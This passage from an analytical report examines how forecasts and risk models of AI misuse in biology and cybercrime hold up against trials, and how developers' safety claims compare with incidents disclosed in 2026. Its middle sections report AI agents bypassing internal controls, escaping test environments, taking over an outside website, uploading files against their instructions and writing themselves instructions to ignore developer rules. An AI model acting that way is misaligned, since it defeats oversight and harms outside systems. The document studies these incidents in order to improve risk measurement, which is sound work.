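| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the AI group were much too high. If the true success rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.3%. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, gave the least accurate forecast.

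The ratios agreed better with the trial. All three are inside its range of 0.24 to 2.62, so it did not refute any group's view of how much AI helps. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 is the closest to the estimate from the combined tasks. This may be luck, because there were only 17 virologists and none of them forecast the ratio itself, which is calculated from two medians. But a forecaster can evidently be wrong about how hard a task is and roughly right about the effect of AI on it, and a risk model needs estimates of both.

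Forecasters seem to have made the opposite mistake about AI's performance on written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for a 2025 study. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The estimates were for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

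The 1.5% estimate is conditional on AI gaining those capabilities, so anyone who uses it also needs to predict when that will happen. Some evidence on the timing is now available. Hong and colleagues cite work in which leading models outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting and biological knowledge, and Parry and colleagues say that scores on AI tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

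Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and were too confident that AI would help novices in the lab. Someone who corrected only the first mistake would raise their risk estimate towards 1.5% as soon as a model passed the virology test. The trial is a reason to hesitate, because the experts' fivefold increase assumes that a model with high scores gives people much more practical help. But the trial doesn't justify discarding the increase, since the experts had several capabilities in mind and people with more training than the novices might benefit more.

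Nobody can test the outbreak risk soon enough to be useful, because excluding even the higher figure at 95% confidence would take 200 years without an outbreak. The forecasters who predicted the trial's results also disagreed about the outbreak risk, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates were also much closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately had a lower median, which fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. It is unknown whether their skill at predicting the trial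 extends to predicting outbreaks, and Cooke's seed questions have the same weakness.

The survey produced some testable predictions. The median forecast was that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. With 77 people in that group, those rates imply five or six successes in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030. The two rates would be hard to distinguish in a single trial, but 20 successes would show that the forecasts were far too low.

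### Estimating how much AI helps cybercriminals

Cyberattacks are common, so a model of them ought to be easier to check than a model of epidemics. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, for attacks that range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each one calculates the expected yearly loss as

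(number of attackers) × (attempts per attacker) × (chance of success) × (damage per success).

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by only 20%, the expected loss slightly more than doubles, to about $41 million.

The team first set a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, using case studies and records of past attacks. Most of these came from the last two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. The team then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability, as measured by two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to give 50 estimates,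 one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks, then discuss them with the others and revise them.

This was too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight models, so the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts. Jackson and colleagues report a concern that this practice is circular, because the tool estimating AI risk is itself an AI model of the kind under assessment.

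The team checked these numbers almost entirely against expert opinion. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and one expert looked through the AI-generated estimates for implausible values. The team also compared the AI's estimates with those of human experts for the ransomware model. The probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three factors are each 70% too low, multiplying them gives a total that is about 97% too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's.

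A human expert who disagrees with an AI may be wrong. The team tested whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people aware of their own uncertainty might. Some did, but others gave ranges that were hardly wider. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline. The team acknowledges that this test measures agreement with the group, and that the whole group could be far from the truth.

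Seven of the nine models show a higher risk with the AI available in late 2025. In the other two, AI appears to reduce the risk. The AI estimators explained that clumsy tools could slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But the team also found that the average can appear to fall because an estimate leaves out rare, very expensive attacks. For example, if nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. If an estimator then says that attacks with AI cost about $1.2 million, with a range too narrow to include the rare disaster, the average appears to fall by 80% even though the typical attack has become more expensive.

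The next step is back-testing, or comparing the model's output with past losses, but the records make this difficult. Attackers publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes, so nobody knows how many attempts failed. Victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and some attacks go unnoticed. Sources give very different values for the same statistic. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether the attacker used AI.

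Even perfect records would not match what the models predict, because the models assume that every attacker has full use of the AI and that defenders do not respond, and neither is true. For example, a model might estimate a baseline loss of $100 million and a loss with AI of $200 million, while the recorded loss the following year is $130 million.

| Possible explanation | Calculation, in millions of dollars |
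|---|---|
| Attackers responsible for 30% of the baseline loss used AI | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 |
| All attackers used AI, but better defences cut losses by 35% | 0.65 × 200 = 130 |
| All attackers used AI, but victims reported only 65% of losses | 0.65 × 200 = 130 |
| The model is wrong, and AI raises losses by only 30% | 1.3 × 100 = 130 |

The model's prediction could still be right under any of the first three explanations. To choose between them and the fourth, an analyst would need to know who used AI, how defences had changed and how much went unreported. The comparison will also get harder as attacks without AI become rare, leaving no current baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to rely on uplift studies with recruited participants.

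Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is a sensible use. They also think the models can already help set priorities. This is less certain, because the estimation error that made AI look harmless in some models could also put the wrong attack at the top of the list.

### Which claims the 2026 incidents contradict

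Developers also make claims in their safety cases about what AI agents will do, and these can now be compared with a record of what agents have done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had bypassed its internal controls during training and acted together in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident" involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials had known about it but not disclosed it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

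On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of other cases. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model under test that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file to the internet and then cited it as a source. In April 2026 an agent in a group that was supposed to use only local files put some of those files online to share them with the other agents. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents, each months after it happened.

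What these incidents contradict depends on the exact wording of the claim.

| Claim in a safety case | Do the incidents contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Our agents cannot reach outside systems without permission | Yes, because a single case is enough |
| Fewer than one run in 100,000 leads to an unauthorised action | Nobody can tell without the number of runs |
| The version we released behaves as intended | Not if the agents were earlier versions that behave differently |
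| The model gives novices little help with biological weapons | No, because that is a different risk |
| A catastrophe is very unlikely | No, though some incidents may be precursors |

The incidents damage control arguments most. A developer that tests a dangerous capability relies on the test environment to keep the agent away from real systems. If an agent can get out, the test itself is a hazard, and a safety case that covers only released models omits that hazard. The incidents also contradict any claim that the agents involved could not get into real systems.

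Observed outcomes are weaker evidence about alignment. OpenAI reported that an unreleased version of its GPT-6 Astra model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's rules, but said that the released version had not. If that is true, the case does not directly contradict a claim about the released version. It does show that training can produce this behaviour, so a reviewer should ask how the company knows that it removed the behaviour rather than just stopped seeing it.

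Some of the worst fears also go beyond the evidence. Many of the disclosed cases look like attempts to complete a task by forbidden means. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. If he is right, the incidents are consistent with a claim that the models have no such goal, although an agent without one can still damage somebody else's computer.

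Developers based most of these claims on tests before release. Researchers told NPR, in the same report, that such tests often fail to predict what an AI system does in the real world. SecureBio, a non-profit group that tests what models can do in biology, also had only four business days to examine Astra before its release, but according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. If evaluators make a fifth as many attempts in four days as they would in 20, a test with no successes gives an upper limit on the success rate that is five times as high.

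A developer's overall judgment of risk is even harder to compare with events, because developers often express it in words. Suppose a company rates the risk from one model "very low" and, after several incidents, rates the next one "low". Readers can infer that the company is more worried, but not whether its estimate rose by a tenth or a hundredfold. No incident could have contradicted the original rating either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cybercrime study, similarly describes predictions that use words such as "significantly" as much harder to falsify than numerical ones.

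Attaching numbers to the words would help only a little if the numbers described catastrophes, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with almost any rating. The company could instead state what it expects to see if the rating is right, such as no more than two escapes from a test environment in the next million runs. Ten escapes would then count against the rating, however the company later described the result.

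### Why the disclosed cases do not give a rate

OpenAI said that its six reports describe individual instances, are not evidence of how often models misbehave, and do not include every case it knew about. Under the company's new procedure, employees flag possible incidents, and safety and alignment staff decide which ones deserve public disclosure. OpenAI's reading of the reports is correct, because the number of published cases depends on what employees notice and what those staff select, as well as on what the models do.

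The reports also lack any figure for exposure, such as the number of runs in which an agent could have done the same thing. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that agents escape from a company's test environment once in a million runs, and a 10% chance that they escape once in 10,000. The company then discloses that at least one agent has escaped. The reviewer needs to know the number of runs to judge how worrying this is.

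| Runs | Chance of at least one escape at the lower rate | At the higher rate | Updated probability of the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 10% | Nearly 100% | 54% |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10% |

One escape in 10,000 runs is alarming. In ten million runs, the reviewer would expect at least one escape whether the rate was one in a million or one in 10,000, so a report that an escape happened is no evidence for the higher rate. The reviewer then needs the full count, which should be about ten at the lower rate and about 1,000 at the higher one.

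As with the gas plant's isolation system, the failure rate should be calculated using only the occasions when the failure could have happened. If a company has four unauthorised uploads in a million runs, the rate appears to be one in 250,000, but it is one in 5,000 if only 20,000 of those runs had internet access.

Trends in disclosed cases are just as unreliable. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in one year and its staff notice 20% of them. The next year the agents cause 50 incidents, but better monitoring catches 80%. The published total doubles from 20 to 40 even though the real number halved, so a regulator that punished the company for the increase would be punishing it for improving its monitoring.

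To make a usable record, a developer would write down, before each training run or release, what it counts as an incident and how many it expects. It would then count the runs of each model version, grouped by whether the agents had internet access and which safeguards were on. It would list every incident, including those that caused no harm, and how each was found. It would start a new count whenever it changed a safeguard.

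The company would also have to estimate how many incidents it misses. In the first American precursor study, researchers did this by rereading a tenth of the reports. An AI developer could have people read a random sample of complete runs, including runs that its automatic monitors had passed as harmless. If they read 3,000 and found no unauthorised action, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 across the runs from which the sample was drawn, provided the readers would have recognised such an action. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs, which is too many for people to read, so the company would have to rely on its monitors and measure how often they fail on known cases.

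Incidents that outsiders discover can also be used to check how complete a company's private log is. Suppose researchers find ten incidents without the company's help, and the log contains six of them. The log then probably captures around 60% of incidents, if the outsiders' cases are typical. They may not be, because outsiders mostly see incidents that affect systems outside the company. The check also requires access to the log itself, because the company may have known about an incident and chosen to leave it out of its published reports.

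According to The Indian Express, OpenAI plans to work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. Such criteria would make companies' cases easier to compare, even where the law already requires some reports. To allow anyone to calculate a rate, they would also have to cover the number of runs.

Companies have understandable reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of how an agent got past a safeguard could help someone repeat it, and a company that reports a weakness early may face lawsuits. Participants in the workshop suggested giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies and protecting companies that report in good faith. Neither concern is a strong reason to withhold the total numbers of runs and incidents. These totals give an attacker very little help, and an outside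 auditor with access to the logs could confirm them without publishing anything else.
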